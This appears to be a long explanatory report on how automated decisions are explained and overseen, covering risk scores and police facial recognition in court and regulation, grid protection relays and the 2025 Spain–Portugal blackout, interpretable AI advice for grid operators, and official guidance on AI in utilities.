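In *State v Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin ruled that a judge could consider a risk score even though the defendant couldn't find out how the software calculated it. Eric Loomis had received a six-year prison term after the judge referred to his score from COMPAS, a commercial program whose maker treated its weighting of the factors as a trade secret. The court ruled against Loomis partly because he could check the answers and public records that went into the score. It said judges must not use a score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it required written warnings about the secrecy and the program's other limits. Justice Shirley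 Abrahamson agreed with the result but complained that the court itself did not understand COMPAS well enough.

The warnings resemble an explanation given in advance. They give judges general reasons to doubt the scores, but a judge still can't tell whether a particular defendant's score is wrong. Loomis could correct false information about himself, but he had no way to argue that the program gave too much weight to accurate information.

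British courts have focused more on whether police control and test their software than on why it matched a given face. In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal found the force's use of live facial recognition unlawful, partly because its policies gave officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras. The force had also breached its equality duty by not properly checking whether the software was biased by race or sex. The supplier had refused to disclose details of its training data, citing commercial confidentiality. The judges thought that might be understandable, but it didn't excuse the force from its own duty. The College of Policing now tells forces to test suppliers' claims, which they can do without seeing the training data.

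Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, challenged the Metropolitan Police's revised policy and lost in April 2026. The High Court held that the policy limits the cameras to crime and missing-person hotspots, protective security operations, and places where specific intelligence suggests a wanted person will be. It found these rules clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions. The claimants had not argued that the policy was disproportionate or that it breached the equality duty, and the judges refused to admit expert reports on the technology's reach and effectiveness. *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* (Page, 2026) argues that this narrow framing left significant questions unanswered. The public can now read the rules for using the cameras, but the judgment gives people no right to know why the software mistook them for someone else.

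The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 comes closer to such a right. It provides for people to receive information about significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement, and to contest them. But an officer decides whether to stop someone after an alert, so a stop would normally fall outside those provisions.

Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches after facial recognition software wrongly matched him to an image from a shop camera and a witness who had not seen the theft in person picked him from a set of photographs. Under a 2024 settlement, Detroit police can't arrest someone on a match alone, or on a match followed only by a photo line-up. The second rule is important because facial recognition selects people who look like the culprit. A witness shown one of them may make the same mistake as the software, so her identification isn't independent evidence.

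Eurasia Review proposes a test that fits this rule: set aside the software's suggestion and ask what reliable evidence still connects the person to the crime. The test works even if nobody can explain the match. Detroit's police ran nine facial recognition searches in 2025, down from 100 in 2023, and one of the nine produced a lead, according to Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police* (2026). Running fewer searches limits how many people a bad match can harm, though the drop doesn't show that the remaining searches were more accurate.

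### What regulators want

The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, audited the Metropolitan Police's use of facial recognition in 2026 and rated its compliance "reasonable" for both live and retrospective use. Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition* reports 18 recommendations on retrospective searches, three of them urgent, and 11 on live use. The force did not refresh its training on the live system or officially record who had completed it. These gaps weaken any claim that its officers understand the system's limits, which they would learn in training.

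In November 2026 the government announced a new law as part of its Police Reform Bill. An independent body would be able to pause deployments, and forces would have to show evidence from independent tests that their software doesn't discriminate. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan but asked what the law would contain, what it would leave to a code of practice, and whether the new body would have enough money and expertise (Biometric Update, *UK biometrics commissioner warns facial recognition oversight plans lack detail*). Big Brother Watch argues that codes of practice offer little accountability if police breach them. JUSTICE (2026), a law reform charity, wants the law to cover any police tool that profiles people or infers information about them, which would include a program like HART.

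### Disclosure, and what police keep back

A defendant needs a more detailed explanation than someone stopped for five minutes. Prosecutors in England and Wales must disclose material that might reasonably undermine their case or help the defence. If a face search led police to the suspect, this material could include the original image, any edits to it, the match threshold, and the ranked list of candidates. If the defendant was fourth on the list, his lawyer will want to know who the first three were and why the detective passed over them. In *State v Arteaga* (2023), a New Jersey appeal court ordered prosecutors to give a man accused of robbery this kind of information, including the software's error rates.

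Police and suppliers have several arguments for disclosing less. Publishing the location of every camera in advance would help wanted people avoid them, and the College of Policing lets forces withhold policy documents that would compromise their tactics. Suppliers fear that competitors will copy their code. In its 2018 form *Self Assessment Tool*, the Metropolitan Police would neither confirm nor deny covert use. In *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*, the force argues that its use of the live system is clearly signposted and that trained officers decide what to do. On that view, the officer's reasons justify the stop, so the reasons for the software's output hardly matter.

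The argument about tactics is a convincing reason to keep future camera locations secret, but a much weaker one for withholding past error rates. Fear of copying justifies restricting who sees the code, which a judge can order, but not withholding test results or stopping a defence expert from running the disputed image through the software again. People might try to cheat a risk score if they knew the factors, but they can't change some of them, such as their age at first arrest. The argument about officers' judgement overlooks the role of the alert, which was why the officers near London Bridge decided to question Thompson.

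Through its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, the government asks public bodies to publish what an algorithmic tool does, what data it uses, how people oversee it and what risks it carries. Central government departments must complete these records for tools within the standard's scope, but police forces publish them voluntarily. Bodies can leave out information for reasons such as national security, law enforcement or commercial confidentiality. A defendant could learn from a record that a force uses face searches, but not whether one led detectives to him.

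A refusal to confirm or deny a search is a problem at trial because the defence can't challenge a match it doesn't know about. Prosecutors can ask a judge to examine sensitive material privately and decide whether fairness requires its disclosure, but this safeguard works only if police recorded the search and told the prosecutor. Big Brother Watch says the inspectorate found that forces were not recording how they used retrospective searches, so someone could become a suspect with no documented reason. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* reports that 22 forces sent national auditors an incomplete return or none.

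## Automatic control in power grids and other utilities

Power companies have let machines disconnect lines without human approval for about a century, and hardly anybody objects. Police forces, by contrast, have had to defend face-matching software in court, even though it only suggests whom to question. The machine that disconnects a line is usually a protective relay, which measures current or voltage and opens a circuit breaker when a reading breaks a preset rule. Engineers choose the rule, test it by feeding the relay artificial faults, and know beforehand what it will do. They also have no real alternative to automatic disconnection, because a short circuit can wreck equipment or destabilise a grid before a person notices the alarm.

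### From a lightning strike to an event report

In an invented example, lightning strikes a transmission line carrying 600 amps. The current alternates 50 times a second, so one cycle lasts 20 milliseconds. Engineers have given the line's relay two rules. Under the first, it trips at once if the current exceeds 5,000 amps. The second is a backup that applies above 1,000 amps, after a delay that shrinks as the current grows. A widely used standard curve sets the delay:

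delay in seconds = 0.14 × T / [(I / Iₛ)^0.02 − 1]

Here I is the measured current, Iₛ is the 1,000-amp setting, and T is a multiplier that the engineers have set to 0.1.

| Time after the strike | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 milliseconds | Current jumps to 8,000 amps |
| 15 milliseconds | The relay's measurement passes 5,000 amps, so the first rule applies |
| 18 milliseconds | The relay sends a trip signal |
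| 60 milliseconds | The breaker has cut the current |

The relay saves an event report. It contains the current and voltage from just before the strike until after the breaker opened, the settings in force, the rule that applied and the time of each signal. The next morning an engineer can use the report to check that the current was above the setting, that the relay responded within one cycle and that the breaker took another 42 milliseconds. She can also calculate that the second rule would have acted after 0.33 seconds if the first had failed.

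This explanation has near-perfect fidelity, but it covers only how the relay applied its settings. If a colleague had typed 500 amps instead of 5,000, the relay would have cut off a healthy line and the event report would show it working correctly. To find out why the setting was wrong, the engineer would have to check the calculations behind it and talk to the colleague.

Real relays are about as quick. In the San Fernando disturbance in California, a crew switched a circuit back on while a stray wire was touching all three of its conductors. Western Power Pool's *Power Insights Podcast Episode 2* puts the time to clear the fault at under three cycles, or less than 50 milliseconds on the American grid. The grid still lost about 1,000 megawatts of solar power. NERC's *San Fernando Disturbance Report*, from the body that oversees grid reliability in North America, traces the loss to inverters,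 the devices that connect solar panels to the grid. Many stopped supplying current during the fault, and most of those took much longer than a second to return to normal. Others tripped, mainly because of overcurrent protection in one manufacturer's equipment. The line relay's event report could not have shown how the inverters behaved.

Readable rules don't prevent arguments about blame, either. In New Zealand, two Contact Energy power stations tripped, and the company blamed Transpower, the grid's owner, for connecting a circuit by hand when the two sides were out of step. Transpower's *System Operator causation and engineering reports* concludes that the resulting disturbance was smaller than a nearby fault would have caused, and recommends naming Contact as the party responsible. Transpower also operates the system, so it was judging a complaint against itself.

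Customers may get a good explanation of why their power was cut without learning why the grid was in trouble. When a generating unit in Puerto Rico tripped on 16 July 2026, the grid's frequency fell and relays automatically disconnected some customers to keep power on for the rest. *Motion to Submit Technical Investigation Report* (2026), filed with the island's energy regulator five weeks later, states that the relays worked exactly as designed. It attributes the long time the unit then spent offline to mechanical problems in the unit and a general shortage of generating capacity, neither of which could be established from relay records.

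### The blackout of Spain and Portugal

At 12.33 pm on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost their entire electricity supply. The blackout involved conventional automation, such as relays and preset controls, and European investigators did not identify any AI system as a cause.

Excessive voltage caused the blackout, the first time this had happened on a European grid. Operators control voltage largely through reactive power, the part of the electrical flow that moves back and forth without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage, while lightly loaded lines raise it.

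ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up an expert panel to investigate the blackout. The times below come from two ENTSO-E documents, a press summary titled *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) and an earlier presentation of the facts titled *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:30 | First significant voltage swings in Spain |
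| After 12:00 | Operators calm oscillations in the grid, which raises the voltage |
| 12:32:57 | 355 megawatts of generation trips in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 megawatts trips in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 megawatts starts to trip across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |
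| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link stops exporting power to France |

Klaus Kaschnitz, who coordinated the panel, placed the point of no return at 12:33:18, according to ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring* (2026). That was 21 seconds after the Granada trip. The trade publication Digital Substation puts the whole cascade at about 90 seconds, counting from smaller trips earlier in the same minute.

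Operators could lower the voltage by connecting shunt reactors, coils that absorb reactive power. About 58 per cent of Spain's reactor capacity was connected at 12:32. Operators had disconnected reactors earlier, when the oscillations pulled the voltage too low, and they had to reconnect the rest by hand. Even if a perfect explanation of the Granada trip had appeared on screen a second later, an operator would have had only 20 seconds to read it, choose a reactor and connect it.

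Automatic load shedding reacted in time, but engineers had designed it for power shortages, when disconnecting customers brings supply and demand back into balance. It could not lower the excessive voltage and may have raised it further, since disconnecting customers lightens the load on the lines.

### The records, and the gaps in them

The investigators used control-room readings, data from generating companies and local networks, and measurements from phasor measurement units, which sample the grid many times a second against a shared clock. One inverter company supplied figures on household solar panels. heise online's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal followed unusual fluctuations* reports that the factual investigation used more than 300 gigabytes of data and involved more than 75 experts.

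The investigators established that the Granada trip occurred when overvoltage protection disconnected a transformer. But the voltage on the grid side was 417.9 kilovolts, below Spain's upper limit of 435, so the grid reading alone doesn't explain the trip. An engineer would also need the relay's setting and the voltage at the point where the relay measured it. Digital Substation reports that some generators tripped instantly on voltage measured away from their grid connection point, and that at least ten trips did not comply with the rules.

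Investigators could not always get that kind of evidence. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) quotes the panel's admission that it could not identify why some generators tripped before the blackout. Their owners said they had no fault recordings. The panel also had trouble establishing the exact order of events because some clocks did not agree closely enough. It warned that its list of trips might be incomplete.

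The grid's frequency provided one check on the missing records, because it falls when generation is lost, and the size of the fall shows roughly how much has gone. The known trips in the third group totalled about 930 megawatts, but the fall in frequency implied a loss of more than 1,100. At least 170 megawatts of lost generation was therefore missing from the records the investigators had then.

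Other data arrived late. Grid operators in Portugal and France delivered theirs on time, but several generating companies and local networks in Spain caused delays. S&P Global reported that measuring equipment had failed along with the power supply, which delayed the Spanish operator's final data for 28 and 29 April. In its own analysis, NREL, a US government energy laboratory, found that the phasor measurement units closest to the trouble were offline. Grid recorders need their own batteries so that they can keep recording when the power fails.

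### Eleven months to an explanation

The panel started work on 12 May 2025, published the facts on 3 October and gave its explanation on 20 March 2026, nearly 11 months after the blackout. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) lists 16 meetings. The October report deliberately left out causes and recommendations, so for more than five months after it appeared, the public had no official European account of why the blackout happened.

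Faster explanations of the blackout came from organisations with a stake in the findings. Red Eléctrica, the Spanish grid operator, published its own report in June 2025, which found that several factors had combined and that no single fault had started the blackout. EPRI, an American research institute, later reviewed the blackout under contracts from the power companies Iberdrola and Endesa, using public information and data the companies supplied. The European panel was slower but more independent. Its two leaders came from Austria and Hungary, which the blackout did not affect, although its 49 members included people from the Spanish and Portuguese operators.

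The panel found a combination of factors rather than a single cause, and several of them came from preset rules. Most Spanish wind and solar plants, for example, kept their reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output. Suppose a plant absorbs 20 units of reactive power when it generates 100 megawatts. If its owner halves the output, it absorbs only 10 units, and the grid's voltage rises. The plant's controls take no account of voltage, so they do not correct the rise. If a relay then disconnects the plant, it absorbs nothing, and the voltage rises further and may trip the relay at another plant.

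Conventional power stations did too little to stop this. Spanish rules required them to match a reactive power target at least 75 per cent of the time, but did not specify how quickly they had to respond and set no financial penalty for falling short. Spain also allowed voltages of up to 435 kilovolts on its main grid, compared with 420 in Portugal, which left little margin before generators began to disconnect. The panel found that many protection settings did not meet the requirements or did not suit the grid's needs.

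Each of these rules was short enough for an engineer to read, but their combined effect was hard to predict. According to Digital Substation, the operators' calculations that morning had shown that the grid could survive the loss of any single component. The incident classification scheme had a similar gap. *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026), a blog post that reproduces part of the final report, notes that Spanish voltage was more than 10 per cent above its nominal value for 16 seconds. The scheme counts a voltage violation only after 30 seconds, so it did not register one in Spain.

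The panel's explanation is useful to engineers, who can change settings and install automatic voltage control. It is much less useful to a shopkeeper who wants compensation for spoiled food, because the panel left liability to the national authorities.

### Learned advice for grid operators

Relays act in milliseconds, but operators often have minutes or hours to relieve an overloaded line. They can do this by changing how lines connect to the busbars (metal bars that join circuits) inside a substation, which sends power along other routes. There are far too many combinations for a person to try them all, so researchers are training software to suggest which to use.

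*Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (Dmitruka and Freivalds, 2026) describes a neural network that learned to run a small simulated grid with 14 substations, 20 lines and 219 possible actions. The researchers then trained a decision tree to copy the network's choices in stressed situations, when at least one line was above 85 per cent of its limit. They tested both on 100 new episodes, each lasting up to three simulated weeks. The grid survived to the end in 3 episodes with no intervention, 37 under the neural network and 59 under the tree.

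The tree may have outperformed the network it was copied from partly because the network's training was incomplete, and better training might reverse the result. The network also sometimes picked a worse action by chance, while the tree always makes the same choice in the same situation.

The tree chose the same action as the network in 78.3 per cent of test situations. But the network relied mainly on how heavily loaded the lines were, while the tree relied mainly on which busbar each element was connected to. As a post-hoc explanation of the network, the tree would therefore often give the wrong reason even when it chose the same action. This problem disappears if a utility uses the tree instead of the network to recommend actions.

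The tree would still take an operator some effort to read, since it has 100 possible endings and reaching one can take up to 18 questions. One ending, which rearranges a single substation, covered 89.6 per cent of the samples. The overall agreement is therefore a poor guide to rare situations, where an operator would most need advice. In one simulation with the tree in control, a line also briefly exceeded 120 per cent of its limit. Dmitruka and Freivalds want safety filters and a conservative fallback before anyone uses such a tree on a real grid. They tested the tree only in simulations, so they have no evidence yet on whether operators can follow its reasons or spot its mistakes.

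AI4REALNET, a research project funded by the European Union and Switzerland, is developing AI for running real networks. One of its papers, *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025), favours assistants that recommend actions to grid operators in real time, rather than full automation. It defines measures of how well a trained assistant copes with disturbances, which testers could use before the assistant goes into service. These measures cover the assistant's performance, so a utility would need separate trials to learn whether operators understand the advice.

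*A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (2026) tests a controller on the project's benchmark. Before choosing an action, the software runs rollouts, which are simulations of what would follow from possible actions. It could therefore answer a contrastive question by showing the operator, for example, that leaving a line alone would lead to an overload in 20 minutes and switching it would not. But the simulator might leave out, say, hundreds of household solar panels that disconnect at high voltage.

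*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes GridOptions as one of the first AI advice tools used in a real control room, and the field as still in its infancy. The operator keeps full control and treats the software's proposals as advice. The framework also considers whether recommendations fit what operators already know, and whether software could help operators learn by showing them how they make decisions. For now, GridOptions mainly supports the decision itself. The framework recommends adding such tools gradually, so that operators have time to learn how far to trust them.

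### Three experiments with nuclear operators

Better evidence about trained utility staff comes from nuclear power. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed operators in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator, which tested whether crews performed better when the displays showed what the automation was doing.

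Whether information about the automation helped operators depended on the kind of automation and where the information appeared. Operators benefited when their main displays showed what the automation of individual components was doing. Separate displays about agent-oriented automation did not bring the same benefit. Skraaning and Jamieson use that term for software that runs the plant more like a colleague.

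Component automation can hide a problem by compensating for it. Suppose a tank has a small leak, and a controller keeps opening a supply valve further to hold the water level steady. An operator who sees only the level will think all is well until the valve can open no further. If the display also shows the valve's position, she can notice the leak much earlier. She already knows what the controller is designed to do, so she doesn't need a written explanation.

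An agent running a long procedure is harder to show this way because it has a plan, alternatives and a history. But the two kinds of display were also in different positions, so it isn't clear how much of the difference came from the automation and how much from having to look at another screen. Skraaning and Jamieson advise caution in assuming that transparency will help with agents. The same applies to advisers like GridOptions, which propose a plan instead of holding one valve steady.

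In *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, a follow-up for the US Department of Energy, Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) write that operators have to understand and predict the automation while they work, whereas plant owners and regulators have to be able to trace its behaviour after a failure.

### What official guidance asks of utilities

In December 2025, nine security agencies from seven countries, led by the American agency CISA, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology is the programmable equipment that monitors and controls physical processes. The guidance is voluntary and covers power, water and other critical services.

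The agencies ask utilities to explore interpretable models where possible and to have operators request documentation of how the AI reaches its outputs. They warn that recovery from a failure can take longer when the AI is opaque, because engineers struggle to work out what went wrong. But they call it "an open question" whether current explanation techniques are good enough for this equipment. They also say that language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions.

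Most of the practical advice is about what to do when nobody can be sure of the explanation. For example, software at a hypothetical water treatment works might recommend raising the chlorine dose from 1.0 to 1.6 milligrams per litre. Under the guidance, the operator would check the water with a separate instrument before agreeing. The works would also set limits in advance, perhaps 0.5 to 1.5 milligrams per litre, and return to its conventional controller whenever the software went outside them. Staff would keep practising manual operation so they could take over, and the contract with the supplier would let them switch off the AI features.

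CISA and its partners want utilities to log the AI's inputs, outputs and times so that investigators can trace its decisions later. The log should identify the AI separately from people and other machines. At the water works, that would show whether an operator or the software changed the dose, which a shared login would conceal.

The guidance also tells utilities to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a human is in the loop. This is sensible at a waterworks, where the operator may have an hour to respond, but it would have achieved little in Spain, where slow manual switching of reactors was one of the causes of the blackout. The agencies acknowledge that problems can escalate before operators notice them, but they don't specify how much time a person needs to give meaningful approval.

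Utilities can start with easier tasks, such as predicting equipment failures. The guidance works through a fictional case in which AI predicts the failure of an industrial generator 30 days ahead. In that time, maintenance staff could run even the slowest explanation method, investigate the reasons it gives and open the machine to check the prediction.
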